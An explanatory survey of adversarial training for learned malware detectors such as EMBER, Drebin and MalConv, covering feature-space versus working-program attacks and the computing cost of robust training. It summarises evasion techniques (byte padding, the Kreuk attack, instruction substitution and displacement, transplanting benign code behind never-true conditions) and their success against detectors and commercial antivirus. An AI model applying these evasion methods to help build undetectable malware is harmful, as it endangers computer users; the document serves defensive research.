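# Adversarial training for malware detectors: its computational cost, and feature-space and Bayesian alternatives

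## What is a learned malware detector, and what is adversarial training?

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers run it, by stealing data, encrypting files for ransom or taking over the machine. Antivirus products have traditionally recognised it by signatures, rules that analysts write by hand to match one small family of malicious files. Signatures seldom match malware that nobody has seen before, and millions of new samples appear, so security companies and researchers also use machine learning. They fit a statistical model, called a learned malware detector, to a large number of files labelled malicious or benign (harmless), then use it to score new files.

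An attacker can evade the detector by altering a malicious program until its score drops, while keeping its harmful behaviour intact. Adversarial training is the standard defence. The defender makes similarly altered samples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where altered samples take very little computing to make. Altering a program while keeping it working can take minutes or hours of computing per sample.

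### From file to score

Dynamic analysis runs a file in an instrumented environment and records what it does, while static analysis looks only at the file's contents. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) uses static analysis because running every file takes a lot of computing, and because some malware checks for the test environment and behaves differently there. Anderson and Roth note in *EMBER* (2018) that a static check can also stop a file before it runs.

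A survey by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, describes a detector as a series of steps. A feature mapping turns a program into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. A classification function then turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1, which one can cautiously interpret as the probability that the program is malicious. The detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The set of all possible feature vectors is called the feature space.

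In one common design, people choose the features. EMBER, the usual reference for Windows files, includes both a dataset of 1.1 million files and the code for turning a file into features. The code parses an executable and records the file size, fields from the headers, the library functions that the program imports, the size and randomness of each section, the frequency of each of the 256 byte values, and some statistics about readable text, such as the number of web addresses. Because the possible function names are unlimited, a fixed formula (a hash) assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots, so that every file yields a vector of the same length. The vector had 2,351 numbers at first and 2,381 in version 2, which mainly added a description of the file's data directories, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022). *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025)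 extended it to 2,568. The classifier released with EMBER uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees of yes-or-no splits, each correcting the errors of those before it.

EMBER contains vectors and labels but not the programs themselves, partly because copyright protects many benign files. It is also much smaller than commercial training sets, which Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, put at tens to hundreds of millions of samples. They published version-2 features for nearly 20 million files, along with about 10 million malware files altered so that they cannot run.

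Drebin, a detector and dataset for Android apps, describes each app with yes-or-no features. One feature, for example, is 1 if the app requests permission to send text messages and 0 if it does not. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the dataset has 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and 545,333 features. The average app has 48 of these features. Four of the eight feature groups come from the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and the permissions it requests, and the other four come from its code.

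The other design learns its features during training. MalConv, a neural network built by Raff and colleagues, takes the raw bytes of a Windows file as input. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes a version that accepts up to 2 MB, padding shorter files and cutting longer ones. The network first replaces each byte value with eight learned numbers, because bytes with close values, such as 65 and 66, are no more alike in meaning than bytes with distant values. It then divides the file into windows of 500 bytes, applies 128 learned filters to every window and keeps only each filter's strongest response across the file. A last layer turns the 128 responses into a score. Because each filter keeps only one response, at most 128 of the roughly 4,195 windows in a full-length file can contribute to the score.

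Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind EMBER and found it about as accurate as the trees. With false alarms limited to at most 0.1% of benign files, the trees caught 92.99% of the malware and MalConv 92.2%. The trees took three hours to train, after 20 hours of feature extraction on a laptop, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes some newer raw-byte detectors that use Transformers, the architecture behind language models. EMBER is still widely used as a benchmark and a feature definition, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026).

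### The attacker

In an evasion attack, someone alters a malicious program after the detector has been trained, so that the detector classifies it as benign. The altered program is called an adversarial example. Experiments limit the alterations with a budget, such as a maximum number of added features or a maximum percentage increase in file size. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.

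Most of the experiments also assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights, but cannot change it. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, makes this assumption. Antivirus companies do not publish their models, but *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) justifies the assumption by transfer. An adversarial example made against one model often fools another that has learned a similar boundary, so an attacker without access can train a substitute and attack that.

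### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

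Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The loss $L$ is a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong. The change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the budget allows. For each input, the inner maximum selects the allowed change that raises the loss most. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst cases over the data, and the outer minimum selects the weights that make this average as small as possible. Training alternates between searching for the worst changes against the current weights and updating the weights on the changed inputs.

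The formula is attractive because it does not refer to any particular attack. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model. But this guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and it is only as reliable as the search for the maximum.

Many implementations keep some ordinary training in the mixture. In the version that Lucas and colleagues write down, each input contributes

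$$\lambda \max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\theta, x, y)$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary training, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the formula above. The common choice is 0.5, which weights the clean and adversarial losses equally.

The usual method for the inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

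The sign of each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether increasing the matching input entry would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only these signs to move each input entry by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. It then applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any entry outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

A toy detector with two features computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1.4$ and converts the result into a probability of malware with the logistic function. A malicious sample has features (0.30, 0.60). The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.10, and the step size is 0.06. Raising $x_1$ increases the probability of malware and raising $x_2$ decreases it, so the gradient of the loss has signs (−, +).

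| Stage | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Probability of malware | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| After step 1 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Step 2, after projection | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the sample already evades the toy detector after the first step. The second step exceeds the budget, so the projection moves both features back to the budget's limit. The outer update then takes a gradient step on the weights (learning rate 0.5), using the altered sample with its true label "malicious". This changes the formula to roughly $2.06x_1 - 2.80x_2 + 1.69$. The altered sample now scores 0.53, so the detector catches it again. The next search starts from the new formula. Benign samples in the same batch counteract this update, which keeps the detector from classifying everything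 as malicious.

### Why the search is cheap for images

Researchers had trained image classifiers on adversarial examples before 2014, but each example required a separate, slow optimisation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced that optimisation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step the full size of the budget. For a linear score like the toy detector's, this step reaches the exact worst case, (0.20, 0.70). In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so PGD takes several smaller steps. On handwritten digits, training with FGSM reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

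Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes weight updates, makes adversarial images quick to compute. One forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient for all pixels at once. An attack of $k$ steps therefore adds about $k$ forward and backward passes to each update. FGSM, with $k=1$, roughly doubles the computation needed for training, which is why *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends it for tasks that need adversarial examples in bulk. Images need no further step because any grid of pixel values within range is an image, but an altered program must still run, and following the gradient does not ensure that it will.

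Mądry and colleagues tested whether a handful of gradient steps comes near the true maximum by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This evidence covers only images and one kind of budget. Even in that setting the protection was partial, with their network for small colour photographs (the CIFAR10 dataset) classifying 46% correctly under the strongest attack.

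### The first adversarially trained malware classifiers

Grosse and colleagues brought adversarial training to malware detection in 2016, in work published at a conference the following year. They attacked neural networks trained on the Drebin dataset by adding up to 20 manifest features to each app, without removing any, and misled most of the networks on more than half of the malware. As one of several defences, they made adversarial examples against a trained network and trained it a little further on them. With 100 such examples, the share of malware that evaded one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to as much as 79%. They retrained only once, on a fixed batch, so the network was never trained on attacks against its updated weights, and they suggested repeating the procedure.

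Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, implemented the full min-max loop. Their detector used 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for each Windows function that a file might call, and the attacker could only add calls. For each batch, they ran 50 gradient steps as if the features were continuous, then rounded the result to zeros and ones. They altered only malware, reasoning that developers of benign software don't want it to look malicious. Without the defence, 99.7% of the malware evaded detection under their attack with randomised rounding. After training against that attack, the detector missed 5.9% of the altered malware, barely more than the 5.7% it missed when the malware was unaltered. It still missed 35.0% of malware altered with Grosse and colleagues' attack, which was not used in training. The false-alarm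 rate rose from 8.2% to 11.8%.

These attacks produced feature vectors, and nobody ran the corresponding programs. Still, the comparison by Podschwadt and Takabi gave adversarial training some further support. Of the four defences they tried, all but adversarial training did worse on malware than on images.

### Measuring a detector

The attack success rate is the share of attacked malware samples that end up classified as benign. Grosse and colleagues don't count malware that the model already missed before it was altered, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues do, so their rates are not directly comparable.

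A success rate also has to come with a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every file cannot be evaded. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. The AUC summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Most of that area lies at false-alarm rates that no user would accept, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss a lot of malware at an acceptable rate. EMBER's decision trees had an AUC of 99.91% on their test set and caught 98.2% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. The classifier of Joyce and colleagues, tested on newer files, also had an AUC above 99%, but it caught 94.48% at the same false-alarm rate, missing about three times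 as large a share of the malware.

For this reason, studies commonly fix the false-alarm rate, often at 0.1%, and report the detection rate there. If a company scanned ten million benign files and ten thousand malicious ones with EMBER's original trees, at a 1% false-alarm rate it would catch 9,820 of the malicious files and wrongly flag 100,000 benign ones. At 0.1%, it would catch about 9,300 and wrongly flag 10,000. The higher rate adds about 520 detections and 90,000 false alarms, each of which may block a program that somebody needs. The adversarially trained model from 2018 had a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, so it would flag 1.18 million of the benign files.

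Such low rates are also hard to measure. EMBER's test set has 100,000 benign files, so a rate of 0.1% is 100 files. Harang and Rudd warn that at this rate and below, chance variation makes models hard to compare. Their test set has 2,834,441 benign files, so 0.1% is about 2,834 files. The 2018 experiment tested on 3,800 benign files, so 0.1% is fewer than four.

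## Why is an adversarial feature vector not yet a working program?

The 2018 attacks by Al-Dujaili and colleagues produced lists of zeros and ones. To use such a list against a real detector, an attacker would have to build a program that matches those features, runs, and does the same harm as the original. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally explains why this is hard. Several later papers on malware use its terms, and Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version under the same title.

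### Changing a vector and changing a program

Let $z$ be a program, $\varphi$ the feature mapping and $x=\varphi(z)$ the program's feature vector. The set of all programs is the problem space. A feature-space attack changes the vector directly:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta\in\Omega} f(x+\delta)$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", so the attack succeeds when $f$ falls below zero. $\Omega$ is the set of changes to the vector that the rules allow, for example all changes that add features and remove none. A problem-space attack instead applies a sequence of transformations $T$ to the program, and the detector computes the features of the result:

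$$\min_{T}\; f(\varphi(T(z)))\quad\text{subject to } T(z)\models\Gamma$$

The sign $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\Gamma$ stands for four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues want every study of real attacks to state:

- **Available transformations:** the alterations that the attacker can make automatically. Some attackers can only add code, for instance.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests. Two programs count as equivalent if they give the same results on all of them.
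- **Plausibility:** a person who inspects the altered program should find nothing odd about it. This usually takes a human judge.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the alteration must survive any cleaning that the defender does before classification, such as deleting code that never runs.

The last constraint rules out even some changes that don't affect an app's behaviour, such as the manifest entries that Grosse and colleagues added. An app that requests a permission it never uses is easy to spot, and a defender can remove the unused request before computing any features.

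$\Gamma$ is at least as strict as $\Omega$, so a real attack can exist only where a feature-space attack exists. A feature-space attack also implies a real one if the attacker can make every allowed change to the vector exactly, without changing anything else. This is usually impossible when altering a program, but it is possible when attacking an image classifier, because each pixel can be changed independently.

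### Running the feature mapping backwards

An attacker who could invert $\varphi$ would compute $x+\delta^*$ and recover the program with those features. The difficulty of inverting $\varphi$ is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. One difficulty is that many programs share the same vector. For example, rearranging a file's bytes leaves EMBER's byte frequencies unchanged, but the rearranged file will almost certainly not run. Other vectors match no program. A vector can record a file size of 1,000 bytes and 2,000 web addresses, but nobody can make a file that small with that many addresses in it.

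*A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) describes a detector that counts n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive bytes or instructions. If an attack requires one more occurrence of some n-gram, there are many ways to add it, but some of them stop the program from running or change its logic.

The lack of an inverse would matter less if $\varphi$ were differentiable. An image classifier's internal features cannot be inverted either, as Pierazzi and colleagues point out, but PGD needs only the gradient, which passes through them to the pixels. For malware, $\varphi$ is not differentiable because programs change in discrete steps. A permission is either in the manifest or not, and one cannot make a function call slightly larger and measure the effect on the score.

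Even MalConv is not differentiable all the way back to the input bytes, because it looks up a set of learned numbers for each byte value. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, illustrate this with two numbers per byte instead of MalConv's eight. In their example, byte 0 is at (1, 2) and byte 1 is at (1, 5). A gradient step moves a byte from (1, 2) to (1, 4.5), which matches no byte value, so the attacker has to round to the nearest one, byte 1. The rounded file may score worse for the attacker than the point the gradient found, so the attack alternates between stepping and rounding.

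Rounding is quick here because each byte has its own position. EMBER's hand-designed features are harder to map back to bytes, since changing one byte can affect several features and most features depend on many bytes. For these detectors, Demetrio and colleagues suggest gradient-free searches that repeatedly alter the program, query the detector for a score, and keep the changes that help.

A program that matches an adversarial feature vector only approximately may still be detected, and an approximate match is often the best an attacker can find. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a program that matches the vector exactly may be detected. Taken literally, this cannot happen, because the detector classifies the vector, and it would be the same one the detector already misclassifies.

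### Side-effect features

The mismatch has a systematic source. To add a function call, the attacker also has to supply valid arguments and import whatever the call depends on. To merge two pieces of code, the attacker may have to rename things that clash. These extra changes show up in the feature vector too, and Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, written $\eta$:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta^*+\eta$$

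The attacker must move from the ideal feature vector to one that some working program has. This resembles the projection step in PGD, but that step follows a fixed rule, whereas no formula describes where the vectors of working programs lie. In general, the attacker learns the side effects $\eta$ only by building the program and measuring it. Because these side effects come from the needs of the program, not from the gradient, they can push the detector's score either way. An attack that only just crosses the detector's boundary in feature space may therefore end up on either side of it. Going well past the boundary leaves some margin for the side effects.

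A hypothetical Drebin-style detector with five yes-or-no features shows both difficulties. It adds the weights of the features present in an app, subtracts 0.4, and flags the app if the total is above zero. The malware in this example secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and the attack may change three of its features.

| Feature | Weight | Original app | Vector from the attack | Working program |
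| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests permission to send text messages | +1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the phone's identification number | +0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains the address of a weather service | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains the address of a map service | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens a network connection | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total after subtracting 0.4** | | **1.4** | **−1.5** | **0.3** |

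The gradient attack picks the three changes that lower the total most, deleting the permission and adding the two addresses. The total is then −1.5, well within the benign range. But Android requires an app to declare the permissions it uses, and removing one causes a runtime error, as Li and colleagues note. Without the permission the malware can't send its messages, so the attacker can't use that deletion.

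The two addresses are harmless strings that any app can contain. If the attacker kept the permission and added both strings, the total would be −0.3, still benign. However, a defender can strip out strings that no code refers to, so the attacker also adds code that uses them, such as a routine that fetches the weather and a map. This code opens a network connection, which changes the fifth feature from 0 to 1 and raises the total to 0.3, so the detector catches the app. (A real Drebin vector would also record the permission for network access.) Once $\Omega$ excludes the deletion, the wanted change is $\delta^*=(0,0,1,1,0)$ and the side effect is $\eta=(0,0,0,0,1)$.

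The same routine can have a different effect in another app. If the malware already opened network connections, adding the routine would lower the total by the full 1.7 instead of 1.1. An attacker therefore has to work out the side effects of a piece of code for each app. The attacker in the toy case could still succeed, since other code might contain the same strings without opening a connection, or add more benign features.

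### Attacks that produce working programs

The simplest way to keep a program working is to leave its instructions alone and put new bytes where they never execute. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) did this by padding, or adding bytes to the end of a Windows file. A small number of bytes, chosen using the gradient, let up to 60% of the malware evade MalConv.

In the same year, Kreuk and others published an attack that places bytes in unused space inside the file as well as at its end. Lucas and colleagues call it the Kreuk attack. It takes FGSM steps at those byte positions, rounds the results to real bytes, and repeats the process several times because each new byte changes the gradient for the others. In the original tests, 99% of the files evaded detection. Demetrio and colleagues added other places to modify, such as header space that Windows keeps only for compatibility with older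 systems. Altering roughly 2% of the input bytes was enough to evade most of the classifiers they tried.

Preprocessing can weaken these attacks. If the defender sets all non-executable bytes to zero before classification, far fewer of the altered files evade detection, and accuracy on unaltered files stays high. Lucas and colleagues caution that an attacker could respond by disguising which bytes are executable.

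*Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from largely the same group, introduced two further attacks. Both change instructions that do run, so this kind of cleaning is useless against them. In-place randomization (IPR) replaces instructions with equivalent ones in the same space. Displacement (Disp) moves pieces of code to another part of the file and fills the gap with instructions that do nothing.

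Disp makes the file bigger, so experiments cap the increase. IPR needs no cap because the file stays the same size, but it cannot alter bytes that have no equivalent. Both methods come from software diversification, a defence that gives each copy of a program a different layout so that attackers cannot rely on knowing it.

Random use of these transformations did not fool the neural networks. The attack in *Malware Makeover* therefore goes through a program function by function, generates candidate changes and keeps only those that shift the byte positions in a direction that raises the detector's loss. With this guidance, the success rate was often close to 100%, and it reached 85% against some commercial antivirus products. The search can take hours for one file and works only on 32-bit Windows programs that are not packed (compressed or encrypted) and that a tool can break down into instructions.

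Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from benign Android apps into Android malware. They targeted Drebin's linear classifier, trained on apps from 2017 and 2018, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. For each of the 500 features that counted most towards "benign", the researchers looked for five pieces of real code containing that feature, together with everything the code needs to be complete.

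They estimated side effects beforehand by putting each piece into a nearly empty app and recording every feature it added. They discarded any piece that made an app look more malicious overall. They also limited each piece to one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous, because early trials had added suspiciously many permissions.

All the malware that was processed without a software error evaded both versions of the classifier. But the program-analysis tool failed on 10.5% of the apps in the easiest setting and 26.7% in the hardest, where the attack had to add the most. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in the tool and exclude the affected apps from the success rate. If they counted as failed attacks, the rate in the hardest setting would be 73.3%, which is still very high against a detector designed to resist evasion.

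The experiment also casts doubt on limits on the number of features an attacker may change. Grosse and colleagues allowed 20 changes per app, but evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 on average. Yet the apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in size and similar statistics from those that evaded the ordinary classifier. One transplanted piece of code adds many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

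A much cruder version of the same idea has some effect even on commercial products. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, took a malicious Android app that 39 of 67 antivirus engines flagged. They inserted a few function calls, chosen at random from those common in benign apps, behind conditions that are never true. The altered app evaded Drebin, and the number of engines flagging it fell to 33.

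### Does the altered program still work?

Ling and colleagues distinguish three requirements that a modified Windows malware file must meet. It must follow the file format, run, and do the same harm as before. A file can meet one requirement and fail the next. Flipping one byte in a program's data section usually breaks no rule of the format, but the program may well crash when it reads that byte. Ransomware that runs without crashing may no longer encrypt the victim's files.

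Some studies argue that their alterations are safe by construction, and others test the result. Pierazzi and colleagues compared several attacks on this point:

| Attack | Alteration | Grounds for believing that the program still works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Padding of Windows files | Adds bytes at the end | By construction: the original code does not change |
| Malicious PDF files | Adds and removes elements | A sandbox run shows the malicious network activity |
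| Windows malware, detected by its function calls | Adds calls that have no effect | A sandbox run shows the same sequence of original calls and return values |
| Earlier transplantation attack on Android | Adds and modifies code | Installing and running each app |
| Transplantation by Pierazzi and colleagues | Adds code that never executes | By construction, plus installing and starting each app on an emulator |

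The way an app was modified can be strong evidence that it still behaves as before. The transplanted Android code sits behind a condition designed to be always false, and in 100 million trials no such condition came out true. Running the app on an emulator adds little evidence. Pierazzi and colleagues call this run a smoke test because it shows that the app starts but cannot explore everything the app might do.

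Testing matters more when an attack modifies existing code. The 2017 Android attack broke most of the apps it altered, on average after about ten modifications. A program can also pass its behavioural test but fail another constraint. The added Windows calls in the table preserved the malware's behaviour, but ordinary program analysis could find and remove the traces they left.

For Windows malware, Ling and colleagues recommend running the original and the altered file in the same sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, and comparing the records. This is about the best check available, but like other dynamic analysis it is slow, and some malware stops its malicious behaviour when it detects the sandbox, as *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) notes. Both files may then do nothing, and their records will match even if the alteration destroyed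 the malicious part.

Many studies don't address whether an adversarial feature vector can be turned into a working program. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years. Roughly 40 of them concerned malware, and many of those worked only in feature space. Park and Yener likewise found in 2020 that many published attacks produce a feature vector but no program. Other attacks do alter Windows malware files. Ling and colleagues write that most of their developers claim to preserve the file's format, its ability to run and its malicious behavior, but support this with only limited inspection of the individual transformations.

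One attack in the survey converts a malware file into a greyscale picture, one pixel per byte, and alters the picture with the usual adversarial methods for images. The detector misclassifies the altered picture, but the changes destroy the file's structure, so the file no longer runs.

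## What does adversarial training on working programs cost?

Before 2023, researchers had adversarially trained malware detectors only on hand-designed features. Lucas and colleagues then trained MalConv, which reads a program's raw bytes, on Windows programs altered in ways meant to keep them working. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* that this approach takes 1 million to 40 million CPU-seconds per detector, or 12 to 463 days on a single processor. The estimate includes only the time spent altering programs, not the time spent updating the detector's weights.

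### The time to alter one program

The time needed to create an adversarial example depends on the attack. A Kreuk attack, which adds bytes that never run, takes about five seconds. IPR replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and Disp moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file. At the settings used to test a finished detector, they average 908 and 487 seconds per program, respectively, according to Lucas and colleagues' follow-up. The same paper gives a range of 5 to 4,424 seconds per example, but the upper figure is itself an average, for an older version of the IPR code. Single files could take far longer, and a few took days until the group fixed the code.

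IPR and Disp are slow because they search a program function by function for alterations that raise the detector's loss. First, a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, has to find the functions. The search also takes time to try alterations that don't help and are discarded. After going through the whole program, the attack can go through it again, because several small alterations to the same function can combine into one that no single step could make. Large programs and complicated functions take the longest.

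Disp takes an average of 28 seconds for one sweep, 45 for three, 63 for five and 101 for ten. These times fit a fixed period of about 20 seconds, presumably for loading and analysing the file, plus about eight seconds per sweep.

Disassembly happens once per file, but the search has to be repeated throughout training because an altered program exploits weaknesses that the detector may no longer have after a few updates. The search also gets slower as the detector becomes harder to fool. Lucas and colleagues found that many attacks early in training fooled the detector within a few sweeps and stopped there, while later attacks almost always used every sweep they were allowed.

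### Training one detector

The training data came from VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows files of up to 5 MB, all first seen in 2020. Its labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 engines flagged it and as benign if none did, so the dataset leaves out files flagged by 1 to 39 engines.

The attacks work only on unpacked files that the disassembler can process, and the group also required the original MalConv to classify each file correctly with high confidence. Of the 222,653 training files, 101,164 qualified. The group's earlier work had altered only 200 programs, so few that a detector could memorise the parts of each program that the attacks never change and use them to recognise every altered version.

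Training started from a MalConv model that already caught 96.08% of the malware at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. One epoch, a full run through the training data, had 55,000 batches of four original programs and four altered ones, so it needed 220,000 altered programs. Making them at 4,424 seconds each would take about 31 years of computing.

Lucas and colleagues reduced this in three ways. They limited training attacks to between one and ten sweeps, instead of the 200 allowed in testing. Earlier results suggested that little would be lost, since most Disp attacks had succeeded in the first sweep and about a third of the successful IPR attacks within five. They removed unnecessary computation and fixed the cases in which the code became extremely slow. With five sweeps, an IPR attack then took 132 seconds instead of 2,116, and a Disp attack took 63 instead of 233. They also found a bug that sometimes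 altered the same bytes twice in one sweep, which may have broken some programs.

Finally, they spread the work over more than 140 workers on 13 servers. Each worker took a program from a queue, loaded the detector's latest weights, altered the program and sent the result to a central process, which batched the results and updated the weights. An epoch then took between one and ten days instead of several months, although individual attacks ran no faster.

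One run that mixed all three attacks took an average of 66 seconds per example. For 220,000 examples, that comes to 14.5 million CPU-seconds (168 days), or about 29 hours if the work is split evenly among 140 workers.

Nobody has trained a detector this way on full-strength IPR and Disp attacks. Lucas and colleagues expected such training to take several months or years, even on their system. At the later average of 908 seconds, one epoch of full-strength IPR would still need more than six CPU-years. This is probably an underestimate, because the test files were all under 512 KB, a tenth the size of the largest training files.

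### Measuring the result

Testing a detector's robustness also takes a lot of computation, and a defender can't save time by using weaker attacks, because these would make the detector look more robust than it is. Lucas and colleagues attacked each detector with 100 malicious programs under seven attack settings (IPR, plus Disp and Kreuk, each with the file allowed to grow by 1%, 3% or 5%). They repeated each attack five times because the attacks involve chance. That makes 3,500 attacks per detector, each allowed up to 200 sweeps.

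In their follow-up, Lucas and colleagues report that testing one detector against the attacks takes 40,000 to three million CPU-seconds, with an average of about 1.5 million, or 17 days of CPU time. In the 2023 experiments, they tested 39 versions, from 13 training configurations saved at three points each. At that average, testing all 39 would have taken nearly two CPU-years. When the group later tested 375 detectors trained by a method that needs less computation, the attacks ran for several months.

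Despite all this computing, the test covers only 100 programs. Repeating the attacks reduces random variation from the attacks but adds no new malware, so a 5% attack success rate still represents only about five programs. Differences of a few percentage points between detectors may well be due to chance.

### What the computing bought

The gains were far larger against the attack used in training. The best detectors reduced the success rate of Disp from 90% to 5%, of IPR from 26% to 6% and of Kreuk from 84% to 30%. Lucas and colleagues judged evasion using a threshold set separately for each detector at a 0.1% false alarm rate, so a detector couldn't gain robustness by flagging more files.

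Training on weak attacks provided much of this robustness. Training on a single sweep of Disp cut the success rate of full Disp attacks from 90% to 30%. Three sweeps brought it to 16%, five to 13% and ten to 9%. (These figures appear to be averages over the three points at which the group saved each detector, which would explain why the best single result is lower, at 5%.) Ten sweeps take more than three times as long per example as one. Training on files that had grown by 1% also protected against Disp attacks that added 5% about as well as training on the larger attacks did. For Kreuk, training on the larger attacks ruined the detector's accuracy on ordinary files and made the attacks more successful than before.

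Random alterations would be a simpler kind of training data. For images, developers often train on randomly cropped or rotated copies, and Lucas and colleagues tried the equivalent for programs, applying the same transformations without regard to the detector's loss. This barely helped:

| Attack | Success before training | After training on random alterations | After training on guided attacks |
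| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disp | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 79% | 30% |
| IPR | 26% | 26% | 6% |

The comparison is slightly unfair for IPR, because the group stopped the random version before half an epoch, and the 6% comes from training with ten sweeps. But random alterations also saved little computing. Guided Disp and Kreuk attacks took at most 12–20% longer to make than random ones. For IPR, the random version was slower, at 478 seconds against 132 for the guided one.

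An attacker can use an attack that the defender did not train on, so Lucas and colleagues' follow-up scores each detector by the attack that works best against it. The next table shows the detector that did best on this measure for each kind of training. The Disp and Kreuk figures are for files that may grow by 5%.

| Trained on | Million CPU-seconds | IPR success | Disp success | Kreuk success |
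| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | 26% | 99% | 95% |
| IPR | 29.5 | 7% | 88% | 94% |
| Disp | 10.1 | 13% | 11% | 71% |
| Kreuk | 0.5 | 19% | 80% | 50% |
| All three | 15.0 | 13% | 21% | 33% |

(The Kreuk detector falls below the general range of one to 40 million. At five seconds each, half a million seconds pays for 100,000 examples, so this version probably comes from before the middle of the epoch.)

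IPR training used the most compute, about 341 CPU-days, and gave the least protection. IPR had been the least successful attack to begin with, and 94% of Kreuk attacks still succeeded after the training. Disp training protected better against attacks it hadn't trained on. It halved the success of IPR, perhaps because both attacks manipulate code in similar ways, and gave some protection against Kreuk. Lucas and colleagues suggest that it helped against Kreuk because both Disp and Kreuk insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, which the detector can learn to discount.

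Training on all three attacks gave the best overall protection and took about 15 million CPU-seconds, or about half a CPU-year. The group also tested this detector on alterations it had never seen, such as renamed or added file sections. It correctly classified 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original MalConv. About half of the malware therefore evaded it, although some of these alterations occasionally break the program.

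### Cost figures from 2026

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured training time for a different attack. They compared training in feature space with training on working programs, using the same detector for both. The detector converts a Windows file into an image, classifies it with a neural network, and is retrained every month on older malware plus 500 recent files. Each monthly update normally takes 0.24 hours.

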